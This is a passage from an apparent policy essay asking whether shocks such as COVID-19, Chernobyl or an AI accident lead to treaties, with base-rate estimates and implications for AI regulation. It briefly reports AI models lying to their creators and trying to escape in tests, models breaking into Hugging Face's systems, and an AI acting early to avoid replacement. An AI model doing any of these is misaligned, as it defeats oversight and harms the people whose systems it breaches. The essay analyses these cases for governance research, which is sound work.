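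The latest round, in November, went better, and a co-chair described considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments now aim to finish the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That would be more than seven years after the WHO declared the emergency, and countries would still have to ratify the agreement.

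The United States will not take part in the treaty. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the WHO and ended its role in the treaty talks. The withdrawal took effect a year later. His administration also rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations, a revision the United States had helped to start.

### Paying for the next pandemic

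Prevention inside a single country needs no treaty, but it also did poorly. In 2021, President Biden proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in the United States, about 0.6 per cent of what the country had just spent on relief. Congress dropped the money as it cut his wider spending plans, and the law that passed in August 2022 included none of it. The proposal's supporters had enough influence to get it onto the agenda, but not to protect it from competing demands.

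Some smaller measures did pass. Congress created a White House office for pandemic policy in December 2022, and the federal government put $5 billion into better coronavirus vaccines and treatments in 2023. Governments also set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank. Experts had estimated that poorer countries needed about $10 billion a year in outside help, and the fund raised roughly $2 billion in its first two years.

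Much of the American effort then lapsed. The White House office lost almost all its staff in 2025. That August, the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on messenger RNA vaccines, the technology behind the fastest vaccines of 2020. Britain had already sold its new national vaccine manufacturing centre in 2022, before it opened.

Screening of DNA orders, one of the safer alternatives to AI in the pandemic example, has advanced further. From July 2027, scientists with US federal grants must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the government's new screening policy, and from October 2027 the same will apply to machines that make DNA, according to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*. Older screening rules apply until then. COVID-19 may not be the main reason for the recent activity. The Trump administration is reviving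 biosecurity work it had cut, amid fears that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

### Soares's argument from gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. Scientists do it to anticipate how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape and start a pandemic, and some people think COVID-19 began this way.

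Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, used policy on gain-of-function research to test hopes about AI policy. In early 2021, he had advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as a practice run. He concluded that it had failed in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, posted as So8res (2022). He considered COVID-19 an enormous *warning shot*, meaning a shock that reveals a larger future danger while there is still time to act on it. Governments still funded gain-of-function research and were nowhere near banning it worldwide.

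Soares thought this should have been the easy case. The research depends largely on public money, and he saw little support for it beyond a handful of scientists who found it interesting. AI has huge commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. If governments could not coordinate on the research after a pandemic that killed millions, he saw little reason to expect them to coordinate on AI after an AI accident.

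He considered two replies himself. One was that AI might need only small or imprecise government interventions, a view he said he did not really understand. The other was that people who take these risks seriously had been too junior to influence pandemic policy and would have more authority in twenty years. He had some sympathy for the second reply, but noted that political movements often expect to become powerful later.

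The most popular comment came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast. He replied that governments are large and inconsistent, so they can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one. COVID-19 was one example, so he would keep perhaps a 10 per cent hope of a sane response to AI. He asked for cases of governments handling something harder.

Other commenters suggested the ban on CFCs, the taboo on chemical weapons and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. Mau thought that limiting nuclear weapons must have been harder than banning gain-of-function research, because many states had strong reasons to want a bomb. LawrenceC agreed, but pointed out that the two superpowers both wanted to stop the spread and could put pressure on smaller states. He thought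 advanced AI would be more useful and much more profitable than most of the weapons governments have failed to ban.

Mau and another commenter, Vaniver, then argued about how much one failure proves. Vaniver said that failing at things that seem easy must be evidence of being unable to do things that seem hard. Mau agreed but thought it fell well short of showing that policy cannot work. Invented figures show how both can be right. Suppose someone initially gives governments a 30 per cent chance of responding well to an AI warning shot. Suppose also that governments capable of responding well would still fail to restrict gain-of-function research 60 per cent of the time, and other governments 95 per cent of the time. The failure then lowers the estimate to about 21 per cent. The estimate would fall much further only if capable governments almost never failed such tests.

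Fabian Schimpf questioned whether governments saw COVID-19 as a warning about laboratories. Officials mostly believed that the virus had come from animals, so banning laboratory work would have contradicted their account. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments were also neglecting vaccine research, which protects against natural viruses too. He added that if officials could not infer the danger of laboratory leaks from a possible leak, they would be unlikely to infer the danger of superintelligence from an early AI accident.

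The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah expected a warning shot to change what AI companies did and to bring more people into safety research, and had never relied mainly on governments. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, multiplied four probabilities: 75 per cent for at least one warning shot, 50 per cent for having a good plan for it, 35 per cent for having enough influence to carry it out, and 5 per cent for the plan making the difference between disaster and a good future. The product is about 0.7 per cent, which he considered quite high for a single route to reducing the risk.

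### How American policy changed after 2022

When Soares wrote, the United States had taken only limited action on gain-of-function research. The government had paused funding for some of it in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews in 2017. A 2021 Senate bill for a lasting ban had stalled. One reader asked Soares whether he would change his mind if governments restricted the research within a year. Congress took a first step within three months, barring the health department from funding work on potential pandemic pathogens in certain countries of concern. In May 2024, the Biden administration published a stricter review policy.

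On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, Trump signed an executive order that went much further. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. In June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, gave scientists until the end of the month to report whether their grants complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The government paused 40 projects that year. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the policy.

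The order gave the White House 120 days to produce the permanent policy, but the policy took 441. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research likely to have any of seven outcomes if the consequences for society could be serious. These outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines and recreating an extinct one. An independent board must review proposals that might come close to banned research. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover purely computational work, such as designing a new pathogen with software, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern.

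In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Scientists were less pleased. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters quoted by 虎嗅网 that the policy could be both too lax and too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

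The policy is only partly in place. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes, with the flagged research on hold until NIH set its own requirements. In practice, the ban so far consists mostly of the pause from 2025.

Soares's claim that governments had achieved almost nothing is therefore out of date for the United States. A shock can have a large effect on policy several years later, when a new government takes over. His broader claim has held up better. The U.S. Government policy does not stop privately funded research, and according to a footnote in it, stopping all such work by American institutions would take a new law. The policy encourages other countries to end the research, but no treaty requires them to. The same administration cut vaccine research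 and left the WHO, so it has not really become sensible about pandemics in the way Soares had hoped.

How the change came about supports Schimpf's point. Another commenter, Roko, had predicted significant action if someone found strong technical evidence that the virus came from a laboratory. Nobody found conclusive evidence, but the new president and many of his supporters believed in a laboratory origin, and their belief was enough to bring about the change. People's explanation of a disaster can therefore affect policy as much as its death toll does.

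### Speed and the number of governments involved

The table compares how long the main measures took after the WHO raised the alarm, on 12 March 2003 for SARS and 30 January 2020 for COVID-19.

| Measure | Who had to agree | Months after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| US relief law of $2.2 trillion | One state | 2 |
| EU recovery fund of €750 billion | 27 states | 6 |
| Britain's authorisation of a vaccine | One state | 10 |
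| New health regulations after SARS | WHO members, with a right to opt out | 26 |
| Amended health regulations after COVID-19 | WHO members, with a right to opt out | 52 |
| US suspension of gain-of-function funding | One state | 63 |
| Adoption of the Pandemic Agreement | WHO members, then 60 ratifications | 64 (not yet in force) |

States adopted emergency measures they could take alone much faster than they agreed on lasting joint prevention. But the number of states involved explains only part of the difference. The United States could stop funding gain-of-function research on its own, yet it took almost as long to do so as the WHO's members took to adopt a treaty. The EU fund needed the agreement of 27 governments and took only six months. The fast measures all dealt with harm that was already reaching the governments' own voters, while the slow ones were meant to prevent future harm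 that might never come.

Voters reinforce this difference. In a study of American elections and disaster spending, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded presidents for relief but not for preparedness. Yet they also estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A government that prevents a pandemic likewise gets little credit, because voters don't see the harm it avoided.

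COVID-19 suggests that if an AI system had just caused serious damage, a government order to domestic companies to stop training it could go from unthinkable to normal within weeks. A treaty to prevent an AI accident that has not happened yet is closer to the Pandemic Agreement. The earlier example used an invented 50% chance that a public programme against engineered pandemics would be adopted. That looks generous unless another outbreak has already begun, because Congress declined to spend $30 billion on preparedness even after the worst pandemic in a century.

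## How often shocks lead to international agreements

Governments reached some kind of international agreement after the Cuban missile crisis, COVID-19 and the discovery of the ozone hole, but people remember these cases partly because of what followed. To judge whether an AI accident would make a treaty possible, one needs to know what share of all comparable shocks led to an agreement that had not been feasible before, and how soon.

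### Two comparisons made with AI in mind

Wilkinson and colleagues used published sources and expert interviews to compare the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. They chose crises that differed in global impact and type of response. Central banks and finance ministries intervened heavily in the financial crisis, a loose network of companies and officials dealt with WannaCry, and governments improvised during the pandemic.

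They conclude that four factors determine how far a crisis leads to effective governance. People must see the event as a shared crisis, and someone must have recognized authority to act. Institutions or procedures for turning decisions into action must already exist. The main players' incentives must also be aligned well enough to keep the reforms in place.

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared plan. A month after the attack, a UN group of government experts on cybersecurity ended its talks without agreeing on a report. Wilkinson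 and colleagues suggest that narrow technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad ones, but their evidence comes mostly from inside Britain, so it shows little about treaties.

A newsletter essay on AI warning shots compares the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and COVID-19. These cases are well documented, often come up in debates about AI, and differ in how much cooperation followed. The essay concludes that an agreement is most likely when a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political incentives are aligned and a solution is ready. It presents this as a rough map rather than a predictive model.

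Choosing cases with different outcomes is a sensible way to look for causes, but it cannot show how common each outcome is, because the mix of outcomes depends on which cases were chosen. The essay's four cases are also too few to test its explanations, since five conditions that can each be present or absent combine in 32 ways. "Political alignment" is especially hard to assess independently, because the best evidence that governments' incentives were aligned is often the agreement itself.

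### Reactor accidents, a banking crisis and a satellite

The fastest treaties came after Chernobyl. A reactor at the plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. In September, five months after the accident, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires countries to warn others of an accident whose radiation could cross borders, and the other sets out how they can ask for and offer help.

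Government experts drafted both texts in about four weeks. They worked this fast partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the same subjects in 1984 and 1985. The Soviet Union was already a member of the agency, so governments did not have to create a forum that both sides in the Cold War would accept. The conventions also required little of states, which did not have to change how they built or ran their reactors and could decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. A convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

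The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 led to no new binding treaty. About 140,000 people left the area, although very little radiation escaped. Other governments studied the accident and improved their training and emergency plans, but saw it mainly as an American regulatory failure. The American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. This institute became the model for a worldwide association of operators, but only after the much worse accident at Chernobyl.

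The disaster at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA's members responded with a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the reactor safety convention to require countries to upgrade existing plants, but a 2015 conference could not agree on this and adopted a declaration instead. The duty to warn other countries, which had been easy to accept, was already law by then, and the upgrades that remained were expensive.

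After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the leaders of the G20 countries began meeting regularly and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the financial system. By December 2010, regulators had agreed on Basel III, standards that require banks to hold more capital against losses. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the crisis hit all the major economies at once and mostly gave more power to existing institutions. Basel III is not a treaty, so each country has to write it into its own rules. Most large economies have done so, though some have delayed the last parts.

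A shock can also speed up a race. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year, the US government had created NASA and a new agency for advanced military research, and was spending more on science education. Many Americans came to believe, wrongly, that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, and this belief helped to justify a large American build-up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, a warning shot also speeds up the race if developers believe that their own system is safer than their rival's.

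The table sets these shocks beside those from earlier sections. Months run from the shock to the adoption or signing of the agreement.

| Shock | What was blocked before | What governments agreed | Months | Binding? | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Control of atomic energy (not yet on the agenda) | Nothing; the Baruch Plan failed | – | – | – |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Limits on long-range missiles | Nothing on missiles | – | – | – |
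| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A nuclear test ban | Limited test ban | Under 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Binding rules on reactor accidents | Nothing beyond voluntary measures | – | – | – |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Worldwide limits on CFCs | Montreal Protocol | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A duty to warn of reactor accidents | Two conventions | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| SARS, 2003 | A wider duty to report outbreaks | New health regulations | 26 | Yes | Yes |
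| Financial crisis, 2008 | Much stricter capital rules for banks | Basel III | 27 | No | Yes, with some delays |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Binding upgrades of old reactors | Action plan | 6 | No | No, the plan has ended |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Binding limits on state cyberattacks | Nothing | – | – | – |
| COVID-19, 2020 | A pandemic treaty | Pandemic Agreement | 64 | Once in force | Not yet in force |

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

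The rate depends on what counts as a success. Seven of the eleven shocks in the table (64 per cent) led to an agreement of some kind. Four (36 per cent) led within three years to a binding agreement that is still in force. Two of those four, the Chernobyl conventions and the health regulations, mostly concern sharing information and offering help. Only the other two, the test ban and the Montreal Protocol (18 per cent of the eleven), made powerful countries give up something they were doing. A treaty to stop the development of dangerous AI would have to do the same.

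The result also depends on the time allowed between a shock and an agreement. In 1967, more than nine years after Sputnik, governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. With a ten-year limit, Sputnik might count as a partial success.

A bigger problem is that these eleven shocks are not a random sample. Most are included because writers on governance use them as examples, and an event is more likely to become an example if it led to an agreement. Few people now mention the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. Western newspapers reported it within a year, and the US government took it as evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty against biological weapons, but the treaty still has no inspections. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A treaty on industrial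 accidents followed nine years later, but only about twenty countries have ratified it. Adding these two cases to the table would lower the middle estimate from four in eleven to four in thirteen, and a thorough search would probably find many more like them.

Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. He cites the League of Nations, which followed the First World War, the United Nations, which followed the Second, and the IAEA, which he traces to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But these examples don't show how often crises lead to new institutions. If there had been 200 crises and ten major institutions, every institution could have followed a crisis even though only 5 per cent of crises led to one. The claim is also too strong, since governments agreed on treaties for Antarctica in 1959 and outer space in 1967 without a disaster in either place. Chesterman himself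 warns that climate change, a slow crisis, has led to far less action.

Drafters of AI treaties sometimes reason from successes as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty, argues that earlier agreements show similar mechanisms to be politically and practically feasible. This is a good answer to someone who thinks no government would ever accept such terms, but it does not show how likely governments are to accept them in any given decade.

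Even in the real successes, the shock may have mattered less than it seems. Governments were already working on the subjects of all four binding agreements before the shocks, and some of these efforts would probably have succeeded anyway. If similar negotiations had a 20 per cent chance of success within three years without a shock (an invented figure) and a 36 per cent chance with one, the shock would have raised the chance by 16 percentage points.

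Selection bias can also make cooperation look rarer than it is. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who has collected cases of technological restraint, argues that it is more common than people assume. Historians have little to write about when a government considers a weapon and quietly drops it. It is hard to say how far this offsets the failures that are missing from the record. Many of Maas's cases concern one country's decision, which is much easier to reach than a treaty between rivals.

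### Studies that start from the shocks

A sound estimate would start with a list of shocks chosen without regard to what followed, such as every accident above a certain death toll. The researcher would decide in advance what counts as an agreement and how long to wait for one, and would compare the results with similar periods without a shock. No study of this kind seems to exist for sudden shocks and international treaties, but several studies in other areas come close.

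Birkland's *After Disaster* started with disasters. He collected figures on deaths, damage and the number of people affected, and measured how much the size of the policy agenda changed in the two years after each event. His counts therefore measure attention. Galanis (2026), writing about climate disasters, calls the gap between their effects on public beliefs and their effects on policy "the attention–policy translation failure". For example, a flood can make voters want stronger climate policy but also use up the money for it.

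Even listing the shocks is difficult. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) acknowledges that nobody can know how much an event focused attention until its effects have appeared, so it calls these events "potential" focusing events when they happen. A list of only the events that turned out to matter would make shocks look more powerful than they are. COVID-19 is a borderline focusing event even in hindsight, because experts had long expected a pandemic and it was not confined to one place.

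The best match for the method is a study of Swiss flood policy. In *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024) identified 13 major floods between 1848 and 2020. Each flood had to be rare and dangerous by hydrological standards, and had to either affect at least five cantons or cause more than 500 million Swiss francs of damage. They chose the floods without considering political consequences. They then looked for fundamental changes in the goals of flood policy and traced whether a flood had contributed to them.

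Three of the 13 floods had done so, those of 1868, 1987 and 2005. They were the three most expensive, each costing at least 1.3 billion francs in adjusted terms, but they did not stand out in deaths or press coverage. In all three cases, influential people already wanted a change of policy. Before the 1868 flood, for instance, the Swiss Forestry Association was warning that cutting down forests made floods worse.

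The flood of 2005 is a doubtful example of a shock changing policy, because Swiss policy had begun to move in the new direction in 1997 and a national guideline set it out in 2001. The flood seems to have confirmed and extended that change. In the two clearer cases, the main laws came slowly, nine years after the flood of 1868 and four years after the flood of 1987.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disasters lead to reform in a much larger sample of 85 countries, using governments' own ratings of their progress on 22 measures to reduce disaster risk. Countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters between 2007 and 2011 improved slightly less, on average, than other countries over the following four years. Japan, which was struck by the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, reported no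 change, while Chile, which also had very heavy losses, reported one of the largest improvements.

About three-quarters of all the countries reported better policies, so the improvement in most countries that had just had a disaster is not evidence that the disaster caused it. A study of only those countries might well have credited the disaster by mistake, because it would have had no other countries for comparison.

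The study has weaknesses that could hide a real effect. Governments scored their own policies, and those that started with good policies had less room to improve. The starting scores also cover the same years as the disasters, so a government that reformed quickly after a flood in 2008 would have a higher starting score and appear to change less. The result is evidence against a strong, general effect of disasters on policy, but it does not rule out large effects in particular countries.

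Both of these studies concern decisions inside one country. The closest evidence on treaties comes from economists who studied pairs of countries that share a river basin, including pairs that never signed a treaty. They estimate that one degree Celsius of warming made a water treaty 16.6 per cent more likely. Including the pairs without treaties avoids studying only successes, but warming is a gradual pressure rather than a shock, and a treaty about sharing water demands much less than one that restrains a military technology.

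Researchers on climate policy face a similar problem when they ask whether a country can cut emissions faster than any country has before. Jessica Jewell and Aleh Cherp recommend comparing a proposed change with similar past changes, then allowing for differences in circumstances and in the capacities of those who must act. An AI treaty would need the same kind of comparison, but it is unclear which past agreements belong in it. Arms control agreements are similar in the rivalry involved, and environmental treaties in the commercial interests. The rate at which shocks lead to agreements may be quite different in the two groups.

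### How wide the uncertainty is

Three floods out of 13 is a rate of 23 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 54 per cent. If the 2005 flood is excluded, the rate falls to 15 per cent, with an interval from about 2 to 45 per cent.

Even if the eleven international shocks in the table were a random sample, they would be too few to give a precise estimate of how often shocks lead to agreements. Four successes out of eleven would give a 95 per cent confidence interval from 11 to 69 per cent. None of the eleven led to a treaty under which the major powers let foreign inspectors into their most sensitive sites, and a strict AI agreement might require such inspections. But no successes in eleven cases is still compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per cent.

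If 30 per cent of shocks led to international agreements, it would take about 80 independent shocks to estimate that rate with a margin of error of ten percentage points. The twentieth century probably had fewer relevant global shocks than that, and those it had were not independent. For example, the institute that American companies set up after Three Mile Island shaped the response to Chernobyl, and the conventions adopted after Chernobyl left less to agree on after Fukushima.

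These intervals allow only for chance, not for the bias towards famous cases, disagreement over what counts as a success, or the differences between AI and everything in the table. The historical record is consistent with either a 10 per cent or a 40 per cent chance that a major shock leads to a binding treaty. If that difference would change someone's decision about whether to build risky AI, they need evidence about the particular shock and the governments that would have to respond, because the historical record cannot settle the question.

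## Whether AI shocks come in time and which way they push

AI differs from CFCs and missiles in ways that could make a useful warning less likely. A shock would help a political alternative only if it came before the harm was irreversible and people connected it with AI. Even then, governments might respond by building faster. The reactions to several AI shocks since 2022 partly test these doubts.

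### Whether a warning would come early enough

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book about the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) doubt that an AI far more capable than people would give any warning, such as a clumsy attempt to seize power that left people time to shut it down. They conclude that any warning shot would have to come from a much weaker system. They also think an AI's harm need not grow in proportion to its abilities, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not necessarily destroy a tenth of the planet.

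Some warning signs have already appeared in weaker systems. Around 2010, people argued that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as roughly "a collective shrug". They expect this to continue, because each incident is only slightly worse than the last and so is no longer news.

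Leicht adds in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that AI disasters may become more likely without any visible increase in harm. If testers catch a dangerous model before its release, or a supplier gets suspicious and refuses an AI agent's order for pathogens, few newspapers will report it. Good safeguards could make the problem worse by stopping amateurs but not a determined group with money and skill, so the first successful attack might be very large. Job losses could also stay out of the headlines, because companies may simply hire slightly fewer people each year.

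A dangerous AI might act before it was sure to win, contrary to what the expectation of no warning assumes. Companies now replace their models every few months, so a model that expected to be replaced might act early, even with poor odds. Today's models are also very good at some tasks and bad at others, so one could misjudge its chances and fail in public.

Near-misses can also attract attention. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, the White House met with AI companies and leading figures in the field. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, describes the meeting as a response to the discovery that AI models could breach other systems' security.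 Leicht's claim that near-misses have almost no political effect therefore looks too strong.

A warning can still come too late for a treaty. After SARS, governments took 26 months to agree on new health rules, and those rules required little of them. If an AI that could escape control arrived two years after the warning, a treaty negotiated just as quickly would come too late. A severe pandemic could even leave governments no time to negotiate, because they would be busy with the sick while AI companies kept working.

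### Disasters that people blame on something else

The first serious harm from AI may not look like an AI problem. Leicht points out that a cyberattack planned with AI could look like the work of an unusually capable gang. Victims would need to restore their power or hospital records first and would investigate the attackers' methods later. By then governments might have passed stricter cybersecurity rules and turned to other issues. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and it is unclear whether the attackers used AI.

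Pandemics are harder still to trace. Scientists disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and nobody has settled where the 1918 influenza began. Even if scientists could show that someone had engineered a pathogen, it might carry no sign that AI had helped. The company that ran the AI might find evidence in its records, but only if it had kept them and the attacker had not spread the work over several accounts and models. The company would also have a motive not to disclose what it found.

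Leicht's remedy is to get much better at identifying AI's part in a crime or disaster. Speed matters because a policy window opens when the harm occurs and may close before a commission reports on the causes.

But people can assign political blame before there is evidence, as the American restrictions on gain-of-function research showed. Yudkowsky and Soares give the more troubling example of Iraq, whose government had little to do with the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States overthrew it after the attacks because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could similarly use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence.

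Uncertainty about the cause therefore makes the response less predictable, and it need not favour the AI industry. It also makes restrictions less secure, since opponents can attack them as soon as the evidence points to another cause. The problem is smaller when an AI acts on its own inside a company's test, as in July 2026, because the company can check what its models did.

### Shocks that strengthen the case for AI

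Suppose a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen that kills a large part of the population. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI companies saying that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards, the companies could say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

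Companies have already made similar arguments. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying operation. It said it would keep developing such models because the same abilities made them crucial for defence. Military shocks could create even more pressure to keep developing AI, just as Sputnik made the United States more interested in rockets. If one AI-guided drone could defeat ten ordinary ones, few generals would see that as a reason to stop.

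A shock such as an engineered pandemic supports the first premise of the necessity claim. In the earlier example, the case for AI failed if governments had a more than 62.5 per cent chance of adopting a public defence programme. The table shows how that threshold changes if a shock doubles one or both of the estimated risks.

| Shock | Estimated pandemic risk | Estimated risk from the AI | Chance of adoption above which the case for AI fails |
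|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2% | 62.5% |
| An engineered pandemic with no known link to AI | 10% | 2% | 87.5% |
| An AI accident | 5% | 4% | 12.5% |
| An engineered pandemic blamed on AI | 10% | 4% | 62.5% |

In this example, an AI accident would nearly destroy the case for AI, while a pandemic with no known link to AI would make it much stronger. If people blamed AI for the pandemic, the two effects would cancel out exactly, even though everyone would be more frightened. The figures are invented, and a real pandemic would also change the chance of adoption. But after the American experience with COVID-19, it would be unwise to assume it would rise to 90 per cent.

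Some people who expect restraint reply that AI, unlike most disasters, threatens politicians personally. A president can survive an oil spill or a distant flood, but an AI that escaped control might kill everyone, including the president. Leaders who understood this might treat the danger as they would an approaching war. The history of nuclear weapons offers limited support for this argument, since leaders took that danger seriously very early and the Baruch Plan still failed.

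### Being ready for a shock

Leicht's title comes from a habit he sees in AI policy. People propose something politically hopeless and, when challenged, say that a wake-up call will soon make it possible. They seldom say what the event would be or what they would do right after it. He compares them to French planners in the 1930s, who saw that Germany was becoming dangerous and hurried to complete the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along the border. In 1940, the German army went around it through the Ardennes.

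The event that gets politicians' attention might also have little to do with catastrophic risk. A faked video of a senior official could cause a stock market panic, and the government would respond with rules for social media. If the issue were unemployment, ministers would call in unions and employers. Others could take over the debate from specialists in catastrophic AI risk. Leicht suspects that this first moment matters most, because by the time of a later shock, parties will have taken sides and legislatures will have passed laws.

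He advises forming alliances in advance with groups that care about other harms from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also want preparation, and stress that officials in several governments would need to have a plan ready. This agrees with Kingdon's finding that a policy window helps people who already have a proposal. Advocates of a ban have a draft treaty against superintelligence, so they are better prepared than Leicht's French planners in at least one respect.

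AI companies could prepare by saying in advance which events would make them stop. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said he might support much stronger regulation if there were better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Unless someone defines beforehand what evidence would be enough, a company can always decide after an accident that the evidence is still too weak.

An accident might also teach engineers less than they hope. In 1967, a fire during a test of the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and later landed on the Moon in six out of seven attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies cannot diagnose failures this way. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. If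 they are right, a warning shot would do more to justify halting development than to show engineers how to make it safe.

### Hoping for a disaster

Some people who worry about AI say privately that they hope for a disaster small enough to survive and large enough to make governments act. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against "praying for a minor catastrophe", mainly because it may never come or may not have the desired effect.

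There is also a moral objection to letting a disaster happen so that governments will learn from it. A researcher who could stop an AI-assisted attack but let it go ahead for this reason would be using the victims as a means. Merely preferring a world with a small accident to one in which everybody dies is a judgment about outcomes and harms nobody. The researcher's choice would have to pass the tests of proportionality and necessity that apply to building risky AI. It would do badly on both, because the deaths would be certain, while the historical record is compatible with only a 10 per cent chance that a major shock leads to a binding treaty. Someone who rejects the necessity claim for AI can hardly accept a weaker version of it for allowing disasters.

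A warning may need to be vivid to get attention, but it doesn't have to involve a real disaster. In October 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Demonstrations of what an AI can do and testimony from company staff are also less harmful ways to get attention than a catastrophe. Waiting for deaths would be hard to justify to the victims' families, and it assumes that people cannot understand the danger without them.

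Safety work that prevents small accidents also removes warnings that might have prevented a larger one. That doesn't justify switching off the safeguards, but governments could require companies to report near misses, as Borelli suggests they do for AI incidents in general. The public would then get much of the information without the harm. These reports would also make it harder for advocates to exaggerate an ambiguous incident, which is tempting for people who think the stakes are enormous.

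### The window after ChatGPT and the retreat of 2025

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was the first big shock in AI policy, though it did little direct harm. Millions of people found that a computer could answer questions in fluent prose. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading company paused. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

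Governments then moved faster than most people would have expected a year earlier. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In December, European negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act, adding rules for general-purpose models to the original 2021 proposal.

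Much of this was easy to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. At a Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

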